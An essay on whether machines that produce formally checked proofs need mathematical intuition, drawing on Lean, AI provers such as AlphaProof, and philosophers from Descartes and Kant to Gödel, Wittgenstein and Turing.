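# Does a machine that produces valid proofs need mathematical intuition?

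## What a valid proof is, and what is being asked

Mathematical intuition loosely means judging that something in mathematics is true, or worth trying, without having worked it out. A proof is a chain of steps from accepted starting points to the theorem. People have usually thought that producing proofs depends on intuition. Quanta Magazine's *Mathematical Beauty, Truth and Proof in the Age of AI* describes mathematicians' everyday work as looking for fresh insights, then translating these intuitions into step-by-step deductions. Computer programs now produce such deductions for very hard theorems, and other programs check them. Either proving never needed intuition, or the machines have some, or the word covers several things and the answer depends on which one is meant.

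The puzzle of what it takes to find a proof is sharpest when a computer can certify the proof before mathematicians can explain why it works. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities, who use and develop a proof-checking program, certified an AI-written proof of that 1859 conjecture about the prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines long, and the communities looked forward to work that would explain its new ideas. As Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, the proof was released only as computer code, so they had no paper to read.

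### Formal and informal proofs

A formal proof is a finite list of statements in an exact language, where each statement is either an axiom (accepted at the outset) or follows from earlier statements by a stated rule. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, gives a version that goes back to the German mathematician David Hilbert and has only one rule. Under that rule, a statement B may be added to the list if A and "if A then B" are already on it. A statement is provable if some list of this kind ends with it. The definition places no conditions on what the statements are about, who wrote the list or how the writer thought of it.

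Hardly anyone writes proofs this way. Nesterov knows of no mathematician who has tried to submit an article in Hilbert's system. Journals print informal proofs, which are arguments for other mathematicians that leave out the steps a trained reader can supply. A typical omission, according to Breaking Math's *The Mathematicians Who Bet Their Careers on a Microsoft Side Project*, is the line a speaker skips because everyone in the room already knows it is true. A proof can contain many such omissions, so formalizing it can take a lot of work. Hales (2026) estimates in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that people needed about 20 work-years to turn the proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack equal spheres, into a formal proof of some 500,000 lines. AI systems now do this kind of translation. Hales's examples from 2026 include Fermat's Last Theorem,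 for which Anthropic generated 13 million lines in 11 days.

A proof checker is a program that tests whether every step of a formal proof obeys the rules. Mathematicians mostly use Lean, which is both a language for writing formal proofs and a checker for them. Leo de Moura introduced it in 2013. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, considers its main attraction to be Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics that Lean has already checked. Hales counts nearly 300,000 theorems in it, and a new proof can cite any of them.

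*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) contains about the smallest Lean proof possible. Let *a* and *b* be natural numbers and let *h* be the assumption that *a* = *b*. The theorem is that *b* = *a*, and the whole proof is `exact h.symm`, which tells Lean to use *h* with its sides swapped. Lean expands this instruction into a fully spelled-out proof and passes it to the kernel, the small, trusted part of the program that checks it.

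The kernel's work takes no judgement. To check one of Hilbert's lists, one goes through the statements in turn, sees whether each is an axiom, and if it is not, looks for the two earlier statements that license it. Each test ends after finitely many comparisons. Lean's rules are richer, but the work is of the same kind, and it is fast. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, records that one independently written checker checked that whole proof in just under 28 minutes. Checkers are programs and can have bugs. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls a short spike of bugs in 2026, in Lean's kernel and in rival checkers. The remedy was more checking, and Breitner counts 36 checkers for Lean proofs and wrote one that comes with a formal proof that it never accepts a false theorem.

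No checker can determine whether the formal statement is the one people had in mind, so somebody has to read it and check. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example. Fermat's Last Theorem, written carelessly in Lean, states that aⁿ + bⁿ is never equal to cⁿ for natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and any *n* of 3 or more. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false and no proof of it will ever pass.

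The people running a checker also need to understand little of the argument. In 2019 the mathematician Peter Scholze finished a proof so complicated that, Quanta Magazine (2021) reported, he could not be sure he had missed nothing, and he asked for it to be checked in Lean. Johan Commelin led the team that checked it, and according to Lean (2026), they verified the proof and even simplified it "without fully understanding" it. The mathematician Daniel Litt, talking to Quanta Magazine about AI, predicted a "divorce between rigor on the paper and rigor in your head". Scholze's proof was an early case of this, though a human had still supplied the ideas.

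In principle, a machine can also find proofs mechanically, by writing out every possible list of statements, shortest first, and running the checker on each. This method will eventually reach a proof if one exists, but otherwise it never stops. It is also impractical because there are too many lists: with ten options at every step, a proof of fifty steps is one of 10⁵⁰ candidates. So any prover (here, any human or artificial system that finds proofs) has to try some steps before others, and the checker is of limited help in choosing. Lean reports at once whether a single step is legal, but the problems caused by a badly chosen intermediate result may become visible only many steps later, as Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*.

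### One theorem, proved twice

The first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*². For example, 1 + 3 = 4, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9, and 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16.

The usual textbook proof goes by induction, which means showing that the claim holds for 1 and that whenever it holds for a number it holds for the next. For *n* = 1 the sum is 1, which is 1². Now suppose the claim holds for *n*, so that

1 + 3 + … + (2*n* − 1) = *n*².

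The next odd number is 2*n* + 1. Adding it to both sides gives *n*² + 2*n* + 1 on the right, which is (*n* + 1)². So the claim holds for *n* + 1, and therefore for every *n*.

The other proof is a picture attributed to Nicomachus of Gerasa, who lived around the year 100. It starts with one dot. Adding three dots around it in an L-shape makes a 2 × 2 square, adding five around that makes a 3 × 3 square, and so on. Each digit below stands for a dot and shows which L-shape the dot belongs to.

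```
1 2 3 4
2 2 3 4
3 3 3 4
4 4 4 4
```

Enlarging a square of dots from side *n* to side *n* + 1 takes *n* dots along one edge, *n* along the other and one for the corner. That makes 2*n* + 1, the next odd number.

The picture is no more rigorous than the induction. It shows four L-shapes and leaves the viewer to see that the fifth and the thousandth will fit in the same way. It also rests on the same fact. Sangwin and Tanswell, in *Developing new picture proofs*, compare many proofs of this theorem and locate the core of the picture proof in the identity (*n* + 1)² − *n*² = 2*n* + 1, which the induction step also uses.

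But the induction cannot begin until somebody has guessed *n*², whereas anyone who starts arranging the dots will see squares appear. The picture also shows 2*n* + 1 as two edges and a corner, while in the algebra it is just what is left over after multiplying out a bracket. D'Alessandro, in *Explanation in Mathematics*, judges that the induction is sound but gives no hint of why odd numbers are related to squares, and that the picture plausibly does explain this.

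Not everyone shares this reaction. Philip Kitcher and James Robert Brown think that inductive proofs typically do explain, in Brown's case because the passage from *n* to *n* + 1 best characterises the natural numbers. Marc Lange argues that they never do. An induction can start from 5 instead of 1 and work both downwards and upwards. If the ordinary proof explains, the claim's truth for 1 helps to explain its truth for 5. If the other proof explains, the claim's truth for 5 helps to explain its truth for 1. Lange sees no relevant difference between the two proofs except where they start, so either both explain or neither does. If both did, the explanation would be circular, so he concludes that neither does. Alan Baker replies that the two-way proof also falls into more separate parts, and may explain less for that reason. His reply seems enough to block Lange's conclusion that inductive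 proofs never explain, but it doesn't show that the induction above explains anything.

Pictures can also fail to enlighten. In another proof of the same theorem, four copies of a staircase built from the first *n* odd numbers fit together into a square of side 2*n*, so four times the sum is 4*n*². When Sangwin and Tanswell used this picture with students, adding two sentences about what the staircases were and how they fitted together made a significant difference to how much it helped.

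Machines can also work with diagrams. Jamnik, Bundy and Green (1999), in *On Automating Diagrammatic Proofs of Arithmetic Arguments*, agree that people often see the insight more clearly in a diagram than in the corresponding algebra. In their program, DIAMOND, a human user proves particular instances of a theorem by operating on a diagram, for example by cutting a square into L-shapes. The program then derives a general proof from these examples and checks that it proves the theorem.

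### How an AI prover works

Present-day provers choose their own proof steps in a loop. A language model, a neural network trained to continue text, proposes one formal step, an entire formal proof, or informal reasoning that a model later turns into formal code. A checker accepts or rejects the formal part. The prover keeps what passed and tries again where it failed.

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes the loop in detail for AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system. Lean holds a state, which records what the proof has established so far and what it still has to show. A network takes the state and produces a list of promising tactics, which are small programs that carry out a step, and an estimate of how hard the rest of the proof will be. Lean runs the tactics, and those that work lead to new states. A search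 program puts most of its effort into the branches with the best estimates. For the odd-number theorem, a sensible first tactic would be induction on *n*, which splits the goal into the case *n* = 1 and the step from *n* to *n* + 1.

The network learned its preferences first by predicting the next piece of text in a corpus of code and mathematics, then by imitating about 300,000 steps from human-written proofs in Mathlib. Finally, it learned from its own attempts. A separate model had translated about a million problems into some 80 million formal statements, which AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove. Each tactic lowers the score by one point, so short proofs score best, and training adjusts the network towards the choices that led to success. The score depends only on whether Lean accepted the steps and how many there were, not on the ideas behind them.

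This takes so many checks that Milikic, Bamas and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs*, trained networks to predict whether Lean would accept a proof without running Lean. The networks were right 87.8% of the time, and mixing their predictions with real Lean results shortened training steps by about 31% with almost no loss in proving ability.

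AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. Two years later, a prover no longer needs special training. Ganguly and colleagues used an off-the-shelf language model, Anthropic's Fable 5, which assigns parts of a problem to copies of itself, more than 300 of them for the hardest proofs. The model then uses their results to choose which approaches to pursue. The system proved all six problems of the 2026 Olympiad and 669 of the 672 in PutnamBench, a collection of problems from an undergraduate competition.

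### What "require" and "intuition" could mean

The claim that proving requires intuition may mean that no valid proof could exist without intuition, or, more weakly, that no prover with limited time could find one without it. It may also be a claim about credit, that a machine without intuition has not proved the theorem and does not know it, whatever it prints.

These claims can have different answers even for the odd numbers. A program could put together formal steps at random until, by luck, Lean accepts the result as a proof that the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*². The proof exists and is valid, which seems to count against the claim about existence, although Lean takes its axioms and rules as given, and perhaps somebody needed intuition to accept those. It does not count against the claim about limited time, because luck that suffices for a five-line proof will not produce one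 of five thousand lines. And a person can accept that the printout is a valid proof while denying that the program proved anything. So someone who answers "no" to the existence claim need not disagree with someone who answers "yes" to one of the others.

"Intuition" is at least as slippery. Writers on mathematics have taken it to be:

- direct insight: seeing, without inference, that an axiom or a single step is true;
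- a power beyond fixed rules: recognising mathematical truths that no fixed set of rules could deliver;
- search guidance: the hunches that make a prover try some next steps before others;
- presentational experience: a conscious state in which a truth seems to be shown to the thinker, and is not merely believed or guessed;
- understanding a proof: a grasp of the whole, which includes such things as why the proof works and how to adapt it.

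## Accepting axioms and seeing that a step follows

A proof checker works from axioms and rules that somebody supplied. Defenders of direct insight think people can simply see that the axioms are true, and many think people can also see that each step of a proof follows. They disagree considerably about what a person sees and how much can be known this way.

### What people are supposed to see

Descartes, in *Rules for the Direction of the Mind*, defines an intuition as a thought so easy and distinct that it leaves no room for doubt, such as the thought that a triangle has just three sides. *Deduction* (Miles and Nolan, 2016) notes that he recognises only one other source of knowledge, deduction, which is a chain with an intuition at every link. To conclude that 2 + 2 = 3 + 1, one must see that 2 + 2 is 4, that 3 + 1 is 4, and that the conclusion necessarily follows from these two facts.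 Nobody can keep every link of a long chain in view, so the certainty of its conclusion depends on memory. Descartes recommends running through the chain repeatedly, faster each time, until one seems to see all of it at once. This is impossible with 17 million lines of Lean. By his standard, a person who relies on a proof checker's result has not deduced the theorem.

Immanuel Kant, in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), uses "intuition" for the immediate presentation of a single thing. His example is 7 + 5 = 12. He argues that the thought of adding 7 and 5 contains only the thought of combining them into one number, not which number that is. To find out, one adds five fingers or dots to the seven, one at a time. Kant calls this constructing a concept, which means working with a particular instance but using only what it shares with every other instance. The square of dots in the proof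 about odd numbers works like this, since its four L-shapes stand for any number of L-shapes.

A checker can work out 7 + 5 without counting on fingers. It defines 5 as the number after 4, 4 as the number after 3, and so on, and it has the rule that *a* + (*b* + 1) = (*a* + *b*) + 1. Applying that rule five times turns 7 + 5 into 12. This may not refute Kant's claim that the sum requires intuition, because rewriting a line of signs five times is rather like counting on five fingers, and Kant himself thought that algebra constructs its objects in symbols. But the example shows that the work can be done without anyone looking at an instance and seeing the answer.

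No number of such calculations proves a claim about every number. Mathematicians use induction for that, and Henri Poincaré, in *Science and Hypothesis* (1902), thought that this was where intuition became indispensable. Once a claim is proved for 1, one inference extends it to 2 and another to 3, so covering every number this way would take infinitely many inferences. Induction condenses them into a single principle. Poincaré argued that logic alone cannot supply this principle, because it takes only finitely many steps, and that experience cannot either, because it covers only finitely many cases. He concluded that the mind has a direct intuition of its own power to repeat an act endlessly, provided the act is possible once.

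Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell explained induction differently. They defined the natural numbers as the things that belong to every collection that contains 0 and, for each number in it, the next number. Induction then follows from what "natural number" means. Similarly, users of Lean declare the natural numbers to be whatever one can build from 0 by repeatedly taking the next number, and Lean generates the induction rule from that declaration. Poincaré objected that one would need induction to show that such definitions are free of contradiction. His objection is fair against anyone who wants to justify induction from nothing, but it gives no reason to think that a prover must have the intuition before it can apply the rule.

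The Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer went further than Poincaré and held that all of mathematics is a mental activity. He thought it begins when a person notices one moment giving way to another and keeps both in mind. Repeating this gives the numbers. In his view, a statement becomes true when somebody carries out a mental construction that verifies it, and written proofs only help people remember the construction and pass it on. So Brouwer would not assert that a given string of digits either occurs somewhere in the decimal expansion of π or never does until someone had found the string or shown that it cannot occur.

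Software can enforce this restriction. Lean derives the principle that every statement is either true or false from an axiom called `Classical.choice`, and it can list the axioms behind any theorem, so a follower of Brouwer could reject proofs that use it. The list needs careful reading. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes a one-line theorem about even numbers for which one Lean release lists the axiom and the previous release does not, because the newer one proves a routine fact differently. But software cannot make anyone carry out the construction in thought. Brouwer takes mathematics to be that construction, so on his view even a good printout is not yet mathematics if nobody has thought it through.

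David Hilbert wanted to rely on much less intuition. In the lecture *On the Infinite* (1925) he starts from rows of strokes, such as || and |||. The equation 2 + 3 = 3 + 2 means that writing ||| after || gives the same row as writing || after |||, which anybody can see. Formal proofs are also finite rows of signs, so we can tell whether they obey the rules by inspecting them in the same way. Hilbert hoped to show by such simple means that the mathematics of the infinite never leads to a contradiction, but Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems blocked this plan in its original form. Hilbert needed intuition to recognise and compare signs, which a proof checker does mechanically.

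The philosopher Charles Parsons has defended a similarly modest kind of intuition in the 1980 paper *Mathematical Intuition* and in later work. When people see three strokes on a page, they also grasp the pattern, which other marks could share. By imagining an arbitrary row of strokes, they can see that they could always add one more. This gives them some grasp of an endless series of patterns, but not knowledge of sets in general, and Parsons doubts that it covers all of arithmetic.

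Gödel claimed far more, holding that people have "something like a perception" even of sets, despite their remoteness from the senses (quoted in Martin 2005, *Gödel's Conceptual Realism*). His evidence was that the axioms of set theory "force themselves upon us as being true", and he saw no reason to trust this perception less than eyesight. To Martin, this view looks like "a rather wild thesis". Parsons (1995), in *Platonism and Mathematical Intuition in Kurt Gödel's Thought*, calls Gödel's conception of intuition strong because it gives intuition a basic role in knowledge of very abstract mathematics, and contrasts it with the more modest conception of Brouwer and the traditional intuitionists.

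The comparison with eyesight is also the weakest part of Gödel's view. Light travels from a chair to the eye, which helps explain why people are usually right about chairs. But sets, as Gödel conceives them, exist outside space and time, and nobody has found a way they could affect a brain. A trained mathematician may well find an axiom irresistible, but years of working with sets might be enough to produce that impression without anything like perception.

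### How insight can mislead

In a 1933 lecture, *The Crisis in Intuition*, the Austrian mathematician Hans Hahn collected cases in which intuition fails. Most people would expect a continuous curve, one without gaps or jumps, to have a tangent everywhere except at some corners. In the 1870s Karl Weierstrass found a continuous curve that has no tangent anywhere. Teiji Takagi's simpler example is the sum of infinitely many zigzag lines. The first has slopes of 1 and −1, and each later one has teeth half as wide and half as high as the one before, so its slopes are also 1 and −1. The heights shrink so quickly that the sum is still a continuous curve. But each new zigzag raises or lowers the slope by 1, so the slope never approaches a fixed value and the curve has no tangent. Not all mathematicians welcomed such curves. *On Gödel's Philosophy of Mathematics, Notes and References* quotes Charles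 Hermite, who turned away in horror from "this lamentable plague of functions".

Another of Hahn's examples is a curve that fills a square. Giuseppe Peano found the first one in 1890, and Hilbert soon gave a version that is easier to picture. Hilbert's version divides a square into four smaller squares and a minute into four equal parts. A moving point spends each part of the minute in a different small square, always crossing into a neighbouring one. Every small square and every part of the minute is then divided into four again, and so on without end. Each point of the original square lies inside a nest of ever smaller squares, which matches a nest of ever shorter stretches of time, so the moving point reaches it at some moment. The moving point never jumps, because in a very short time it can only pass through very small, adjacent squares.

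Hahn concluded that intuition is force of habit rather than a source of knowledge. His examples support this for the visual imagination of curves, and they are a good reason not to settle questions about continuity with a picture. But they don't support it for everything philosophers have called intuition. A reader who accepts the square-filling curve has followed a series of small steps that each seemed right, and has probably pictured the nested squares as well. The examples don't cast doubt on comparing strokes, or on concluding that two things equal to 4 are equal to each other.

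The history of set theory bears more directly on Gödel's claim. It looks as obvious as any axiom that for every condition there is a set of exactly the things that meet it. In 1901 Russell considered the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. If it is a member of itself, then it is not, and if it is not, then it is. So this axiom is false. Gödel thought such paradoxes were no worse for mathematics than optical illusions are for physics. But people can correct an optical illusion by measuring the object or walking round it, whereas they can correct a supposed perception of sets only by using other axioms and what follows from them.

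In *What Is Cantor's Continuum Problem?* (1947), Gödel suggested that mathematicians could accept a new axiom because of its consequences, even if it did not seem evident. A successful axiom would have many consequences that mathematicians could also prove without it, but it would make the proofs shorter and easier to find. It would also clarify a whole field. Mathematicians would then have the same kind of reason to accept the axiom as they have to accept a well-established physical theory.

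The axiom of choice illustrates both considerations. It states that, given any collection of non-empty sets, there is a way to pick one member from each. Most people find this plausible. But it also implies, as Stefan Banach and Alfred Tarski proved in 1924, that one can divide a solid ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kurt Gödel*, Gödel proved in 1935 that the axiom cannot be disproved from the other standard axioms. Paul Cohen proved in 1963 that it cannot be proved from them either. Most mathematicians kept it despite the Banach-Tarski result because so much other mathematics depends on it. Lean provides it as `Classical.choice`.

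Judging axioms by their consequences does not require perceiving sets, and a machine that is good at deriving consequences could do much of the work. But the method can't be used for everything, because it requires rules for deriving the consequences and already accepted statements to compare them against. So people have to accept something they have not derived, even if they do so out of habit or agreement rather than insight.

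### The step from one line to the next

Descartes wanted an intuition at every step as well as at the start. Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, took what is in effect the same step, with triangles, and showed in 1895 how it can go wrong. His Tortoise accepts two statements:

- (A) Things equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- (B) Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.

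Achilles wants the Tortoise to accept the conclusion, Z, that the two sides of the triangle are equal to each other. The Tortoise asks why it must. Achilles writes a further statement, C, in his notebook, which says that if premises A and B are true then Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts A, B and C, but still asks why it must accept Z. Achilles adds D, that if A, B and C are true then Z must be true, and then a similar E. When the narrator comes back some months later, they have reached a thousand and one steps, and the Tortoise expects several million more.

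Each statement that Achilles adds is true, but none of them helps, because the Tortoise only collects statements and never draws a conclusion from them. The same problem arises if intuition supplies an extra truth, such as C, because one would then need another intuition to see that Z follows from A, B and C. The usual remedy is to separate premises from rules. The rule that Achilles needs is modus ponens, the only rule in Hilbert's system of formal proof. According to Platonic Realms' *Carroll's Paradox*, one must grant it as a rule before one can reach a conclusion.

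In a proof checker, this separation is part of the design. A simple checker that has "P" and "if P then Q" on its list compares "P" with the part of the second sentence between "if" and "then". If they match sign for sign, it adds "Q" to the list. It does this without a sentence like C on the list. A user could add C to the axioms, but the program would still have to apply modus ponens to derive anything from it. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, describes a design by Robin Milner in which theorems are a protected kind of data and the rules of inference are the operations that create them. In Lean, a proof of "if P then Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. To use it, one applies it to a proof of P, and the kernel checks that the argument is in fact a proof of P.

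This explains how a checker reaches Z, but not why anyone should trust the rule it used. One can argue that if "P" and "if P then Q" are both true then "Q" must be true too, but the argument itself uses modus ponens, so it will satisfy people who already reason this way but not the Tortoise. Human provers, like machines, have to start drawing conclusions without a prior proof that doing so is justified.

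Ludwig Wittgenstein raised a related problem about going on in the same way. In the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), a teacher trains a pupil to add 2 repeatedly. The pupil does well up to 1000 and then writes 1004, 1008, 1012, believing that this is the same as before. The rest of us write 1002, and Wittgenstein says it would be almost more correct to speak of a new decision at each step than of a new intuition. If intuition is an inner voice, we still have to know how to obey it, and it might be mistaken. He doesn't mean that people deliberate over 1002, since they normally just write it. On the most common reading, 1002 is correct because of the shared practice of adding that the teacher is trying to pass on.

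A checker also applies its rules without an intuition or a decision, but its behaviour cannot be the standard of correctness. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, and Lean's kernel accepted it. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) reports that the kernel failed to check part of a certain kind of definition, which made it possible to prove any statement. An outdated version of a second checker also accepted the proof, because of an unrelated bug. Everyone described this as a bug rather than a discovery about numbers, and they could do so only because their idea of the rules did not depend on what the programs did.

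Paulson knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that a kernel had missed, and doubts that rechecking is worth the effort. de Moura thinks rechecking still works, since the false proof had to get past two different programs through two different bugs. Paulson is considering the errors that second checkers have caught so far, while de Moura is considering how much harder they make it to get a false proof through. Breitner's checker goes further because it is formally verified. But according to de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, Lean's official kernel checked the proof that verifies it, and that proof assumes that the set theory it uses is consistent. The proof makes programming mistakes in the checker much less of a worry, so any remaining doubts come back to the axioms.

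### Proofs from a language model

Wittgenstein's problem has also become an argument against AI provers. In *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, Tanswell and Berg argue that proofs written by language models can never give properly mathematical justification, however reliable the models become. A model learns from finitely many examples, which always fit more than one rule. Saul Kripke's example is "quus", an operation that agrees with addition on all the numbers people have tried but differs on some they haven't. Tanswell and Berg imagine a model for which 2 + 2 is 4 except on line 1389 of a proof, where it is 5. No amount of past success rules this out. They therefore compare trusting the model to trusting the Miller–Rabin test, which can make us as confident as we like that a number is prime but does not prove it.

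People also learn to add from finitely many examples. Tanswell and Berg reply that people share a biology and a culture, and that long experience shows that their misunderstandings are rare and easy to correct, whereas language models respond in strange and unpredictable ways. This reply fits poorly with the rest of the argument, whose conclusion is supposed to hold however reliable the models become. Strange responses are a form of unreliability, so they would matter less as models improved. The lack of a shared biology would remain, and it is some reason not to accept a model's claim that a theorem is true without a proof.

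If people have settled the formal statement and a model writes the proof, nobody has to trust the model, because a checker tests every line. If line 1389 contains 2 + 2 = 5, the checker rejects the proof. If every line passes, the proof is valid whatever concepts the model used, even if it had none. Tanswell and Berg quote the computer scientist Talia Ringer making this point. They reply that a model may also have to translate an informal proof into a formal one, and may add an assumption or produce a valid proof of something else.

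The translation is a real weak point, but how much it matters depends on what the model translates. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, distinguish translating only a proof, when the formal theorem is already right, from faithfully translating a whole text, including its definitions and theorems. In the first case, if Lean accepts the formal proof, the theorem is proved, even if that proof has little to do with the informal one. Lean's acceptance doesn't show that the informal proof was correct. Bastounis and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. They argue that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written argument that solutions can blow up. This mismatch is a problem for anyone who wants to learn from the written argument, but it doesn't invalidate the formal proof.

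People had written a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis well before there was a proof. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) reports on the project that produced the statement for Mathlib. Readers could therefore examine a version that did not depend on the AI system's grasp of the problem.

Tanswell and Berg could still object that a verdict from a computer is empirical evidence. They recall that Thomas Tymoczko criticised the 1977 proof that four colours are enough for any map. He argued that people know the theorem partly by experiment, because part of the proof is a calculation too long for anyone to survey. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker replied in 1980 that ordinary proofs also depend on the assumption that people calculated correctly. Whichever side is right, the objection applies equally to a formal proof that humans wrote by hand, so it doesn't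 depend on how language models learn.

The argument is stronger against informal proofs. Tanswell and Berg accept that a reader who can check such a proof in the traditional way may be justified by it, but they think this justification is largely illusory for proofs of any complexity. The machine does the creative part while a person watches for rare mistakes, which people are bad at, and the fluent mathematical prose makes the mistakes harder to spot. Experts reading each other's work also know where humans tend to make mistakes, but a model may make them in other places. These are good practical reasons for asking for a formal proof.

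### Reading the statement

That leaves the formal statement, which somebody has to read. A false version, like the careless one of Fermat's Last Theorem, does little harm, because it can have no proof. A statement that is true but too weak is more dangerous. Suppose someone wants to prove that the prime numbers never run out, so that above every number *n* there is a prime *p*, and writes this in Lean:

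```
theorem primes_never_run_out :
    ∀ n : ℕ, ∃ p : ℕ, p > n → Nat.Prime p :=
  fun _ => ⟨2, fun _ => Nat.prime_two⟩
```

The second line should read "for every *n* there is a *p* such that *p* is greater than *n* and *p* is prime". But the arrow means "if … then", so the line reads "for every *n* there is a *p* such that, if *p* is greater than *n*, then *p* is prime". Choosing 2 for *p* always satisfies this, because 2 is prime whether or not it is greater than *n*. The last line is a correct formal proof that uses only the fact that 2 is prime. Lean does not check whether the theorem's name matches its statement. Replacing the arrow with `∧`, the sign for "and", corrects the statement, and the proof then no longer works.

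Less subtle mismatches are common. Of 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, Xena counts around 38 whose code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did. One of these papers announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from the same paper. Artificial Wasteland reviewed the 26 Lean files behind its own web pages and found that six checkers accepted all of them, but that thirteen statements on the pages claimed more than the files did.

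Reading the formal statement can itself take a lot of work. Xena describes a formal version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, whose statement alone relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions beyond Mathlib. In *The Wandering Must Continue*, Park (2026) argues that judging whether a string of symbols means what people intend is often the hardest part of mathematics, and that no certificate can contain this judgement. A machine can help with it, for example by trying small numbers or pointing out that the arrow above looks odd. But the intended meaning depends on the people who asked the question, so the machine needs to compare the statement with what they say they meant, or with a good record of it.

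People can also check that a statement is right by testing what follows from it, as Gödel proposed to do with axioms, rather than by seeing at a glance that it is right. From the intended theorem about primes, one can deduce that there is a prime above 100, but with the faulty one this has to be proved separately. Xena gives a much larger example in the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups. The company Axiom produced a formal proof whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena reports meeting nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully. The strongest evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof went through, since a list with a group missing would have made the theorem false. However, this would not have revealed an error that made the theorem easier to prove.

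## Whether intuition goes beyond every fixed set of rules

A proof checker applies only the axioms and rules that people have settled on. In 1931 Gödel proved that any fixed system of this kind leaves some truths about whole numbers unproved. People seem able to recognise some of these truths anyway, which has led several philosophers and scientists to think that mathematical intuition is a power no rule-following machine could have.

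### A true sentence that the rules cannot reach

Let T be a formal system that covers addition and multiplication of whole numbers and whose proofs a program can check. T is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Gödel constructed a sentence G that T cannot prove if T is consistent.

The construction first assigns each formula a number. If the sign 0 has the code 1 and = has the code 2, the formula 0 = 0 gets the number 2¹ × 3² × 5¹, which is 90. Lists of formulas get numbers in a similar way. Whether a given list is a proof of a given formula then becomes a question about two numbers, which T can settle by calculation.

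Now take a formula with a blank, F(x): "No number codes a proof of the formula that results from putting x into the blank of formula number x." This formula has a number too, which we can call f. Putting f into the blank gives the sentence G: "No number codes a proof of the formula that results from putting f into the blank of formula number f." But the formula that results is G itself. So G is true exactly when T has no proof of G. The rest of the argument is short:

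1. Suppose T had a proof of G. That proof would have a number, *m*.
2. T could check by calculation that *m* codes a proof of G, and so prove that some number does.
3. This is the negation of G. T would then prove both G and its negation, so it would be inconsistent.
4. So if T is consistent, it has no proof of G.
5. G is true exactly when T has no proof of it. So if T is consistent, G is true.

Gödel also proved, as part of the first incompleteness theorem, that T cannot disprove G. He had to assume slightly more than the consistency of T, but J. Barkley Rosser later found another sentence that T can neither prove nor disprove as long as T is consistent.

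By the second incompleteness theorem, no consistent T proves its own consistency. An inconsistent system proves everything, including that 2 is not equal to 2, so *God, the Devil, and Gödel* (Benacerraf 2003) expresses the consistency of T as the statement that no number codes a proof of "2 ≠ 2". The reasoning above is elementary enough to carry out inside T, so T proves "if T is consistent, then G". If T also proved that it was consistent, it would prove G by modus ponens, and we have just seen that a consistent T cannot do that.

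### Turing on intuition and ingenuity

Anyone who believes that T is consistent can add its consistency as a new axiom. The larger system proves G, but it has an unprovable sentence of its own. In *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1939), Alan Turing studied what happens when one keeps adding such axioms and asked how much intuition this takes.

Turing divided mathematical reasoning into two faculties, intuition and ingenuity. Intuition is the ability to make spontaneous judgements without conscious reasoning. These judgements are usually, but not always, correct. For example, someone may judge intuitively that every whole number greater than 1 splits into primes in only one way. A detailed proof of this also relies on intuitive judgements, but smaller ones that are less open to doubt. Ingenuity is the skill of arranging propositions or drawings so that the proof needs only these safer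 judgements. In a formal system, where rules have replaced the intuitive steps, ingenuity is the skill of choosing the steps that lead to the theorem.

Turing would count a hunch about which step to try next as ingenuity, though many people today would call it intuition. He thought ingenuity was unnecessary in theory, because in an exhaustive search through all proofs "ingenuity is replaced by patience". Gödel's theorem shows that no fixed system can do without intuition in the same way. Turing hoped at least to confine intuition to one clearly marked kind of step.

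The procedure starts with a system T₀. Adding the statement that T₀ is consistent gives T₁, adding the statement that T₁ is consistent gives T₂, and so on. Putting all of these together gives a system called T_ω, which also has a consistency statement one can add, giving T_ω+1. The labels are ordinals, which continue the count past all the finite numbers. (Turing's own version adds rather more at each stage, namely "if the system proves A, then A" for every formula A. Consistency is the case where A is an obvious falsehood.)

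To state that T_ω or any later system is consistent, one must specify an infinite series of systems, and the only way to do that is to give a program that lists them. This program serves as a notation for the ordinal. Different programs can list the same systems, but each consistency statement mentions its program, so the statements differ and can have different consequences.

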